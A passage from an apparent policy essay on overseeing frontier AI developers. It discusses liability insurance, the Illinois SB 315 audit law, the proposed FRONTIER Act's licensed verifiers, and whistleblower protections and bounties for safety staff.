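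An insurer also has less reason than the public to want its findings published. If it discovers a fault that has already harmed people, publishing the finding may lead to lawsuits the insurer has to pay for. No insurer can pay for a catastrophe that destroys the economy, so the premium would not reflect the risk that worries many safety researchers most.

A higher compulsory limit would reduce the gap between the insurer's losses and the public's, but insurers may refuse to offer it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems.

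Insurers would also need far better information. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and its insurers still price risk without doing much to reduce it. Compulsory insurance would therefore probably work better alongside independent audits than in place of them.

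### The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and AVERI had endorsed it. The bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need not start yearly audits until 2028.

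Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the independence rules bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and bar payment that depends on the result. The developer can still choose the auditor, pay it and hire a different one the following year.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, has similar rules but would add more controls. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, and the audit report would have to disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. This suggests that the ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, while a team member might be allowed to own shares.

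A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation. The Department of Commerce would license these organisations and check where their money comes from. Two of the bill's other provisions could make them stricter:

- They would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.
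- They could lose their licence if a model they approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless they had found the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out.

The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a reason not to be lenient, much as an insurance policy does. But officials may learn that an approval was wrong only after an accident. The developer would also still choose the verifier, and a strict one could lose the contract at any time. The bill also requires the government to report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

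Neither law's ban on financial interests clearly covers donations from a developer's staff, though METR refuses such donations. The federal licensing rules would at least require verifiers to report their funding sources.

The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in November. Kalkar and colleagues also report that California enacted SB 813 in September, which lets the state approve verifiers but does not require developers to use them. The Institute for Law and AI wrote that SB 813 had failed, but the Institute was describing a different version of the bill, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

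### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff who report their own employer. It covers employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation, ask a court to stop it and recover their lawyers' fees.

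This protection could be valuable to an assessor with $6 million of unvested shares, because vesting could resume if a court ordered the company to give the assessor their job back. However, a case may take years, and the assessor would have to show that the company fired them because of the report.

The California law also leaves gaps. It would probably not have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, so it probably doesn't cover a public post or a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR. Evaluators' staff are not the developer's employees, so they need separate protection.

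Illinois's law requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and give directors quarterly summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that staff can call a state hotline, and that New York's AI safety law has no whistleblower protections. Anonymity helps people who fear dismissal, but a report isn't really anonymous if only three people could have written it.

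In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law. Victims of retaliation could seek their old job and twice their lost pay. For someone whose wealth is mostly in equity, the value of this remedy would depend largely on whether a court counted lost shares as pay. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, also included a section on protecting AI whistleblowers.

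Protection from retaliation is meant to restore what a whistleblower has lost, whereas an award could leave them better off for speaking up. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A safety researcher could qualify by showing that a developer had misled investors about a dangerous model. But the SEC usually excludes internal auditors and compliance staff unless they meet extra conditions, such as waiting 120 days after reporting the problem internally. It is unclear whether the SEC would treat AI safety staff the same way.

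Brundage and colleagues suggest whistleblowing bounties as one way to find out whether a developer is hiding information from its auditors. An award of 30% of the penalty would replace $6 million of lost equity if the penalty were $20 million. If only one report in four led to an award, the penalty would need to be $80 million for the expected award to match the loss. The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day could reach $20 million in 20 days for a single violation, but a 30% award based on one day's fine for that violation would be at most $300,000.

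Awards could also encourage staff to let a violation continue until the likely penalty is larger. Reducing the award for unreasonable delay would weaken that incentive. But no award based on fines would help an assessor who warns about a dangerous but lawful release, since there would be no fine to share.
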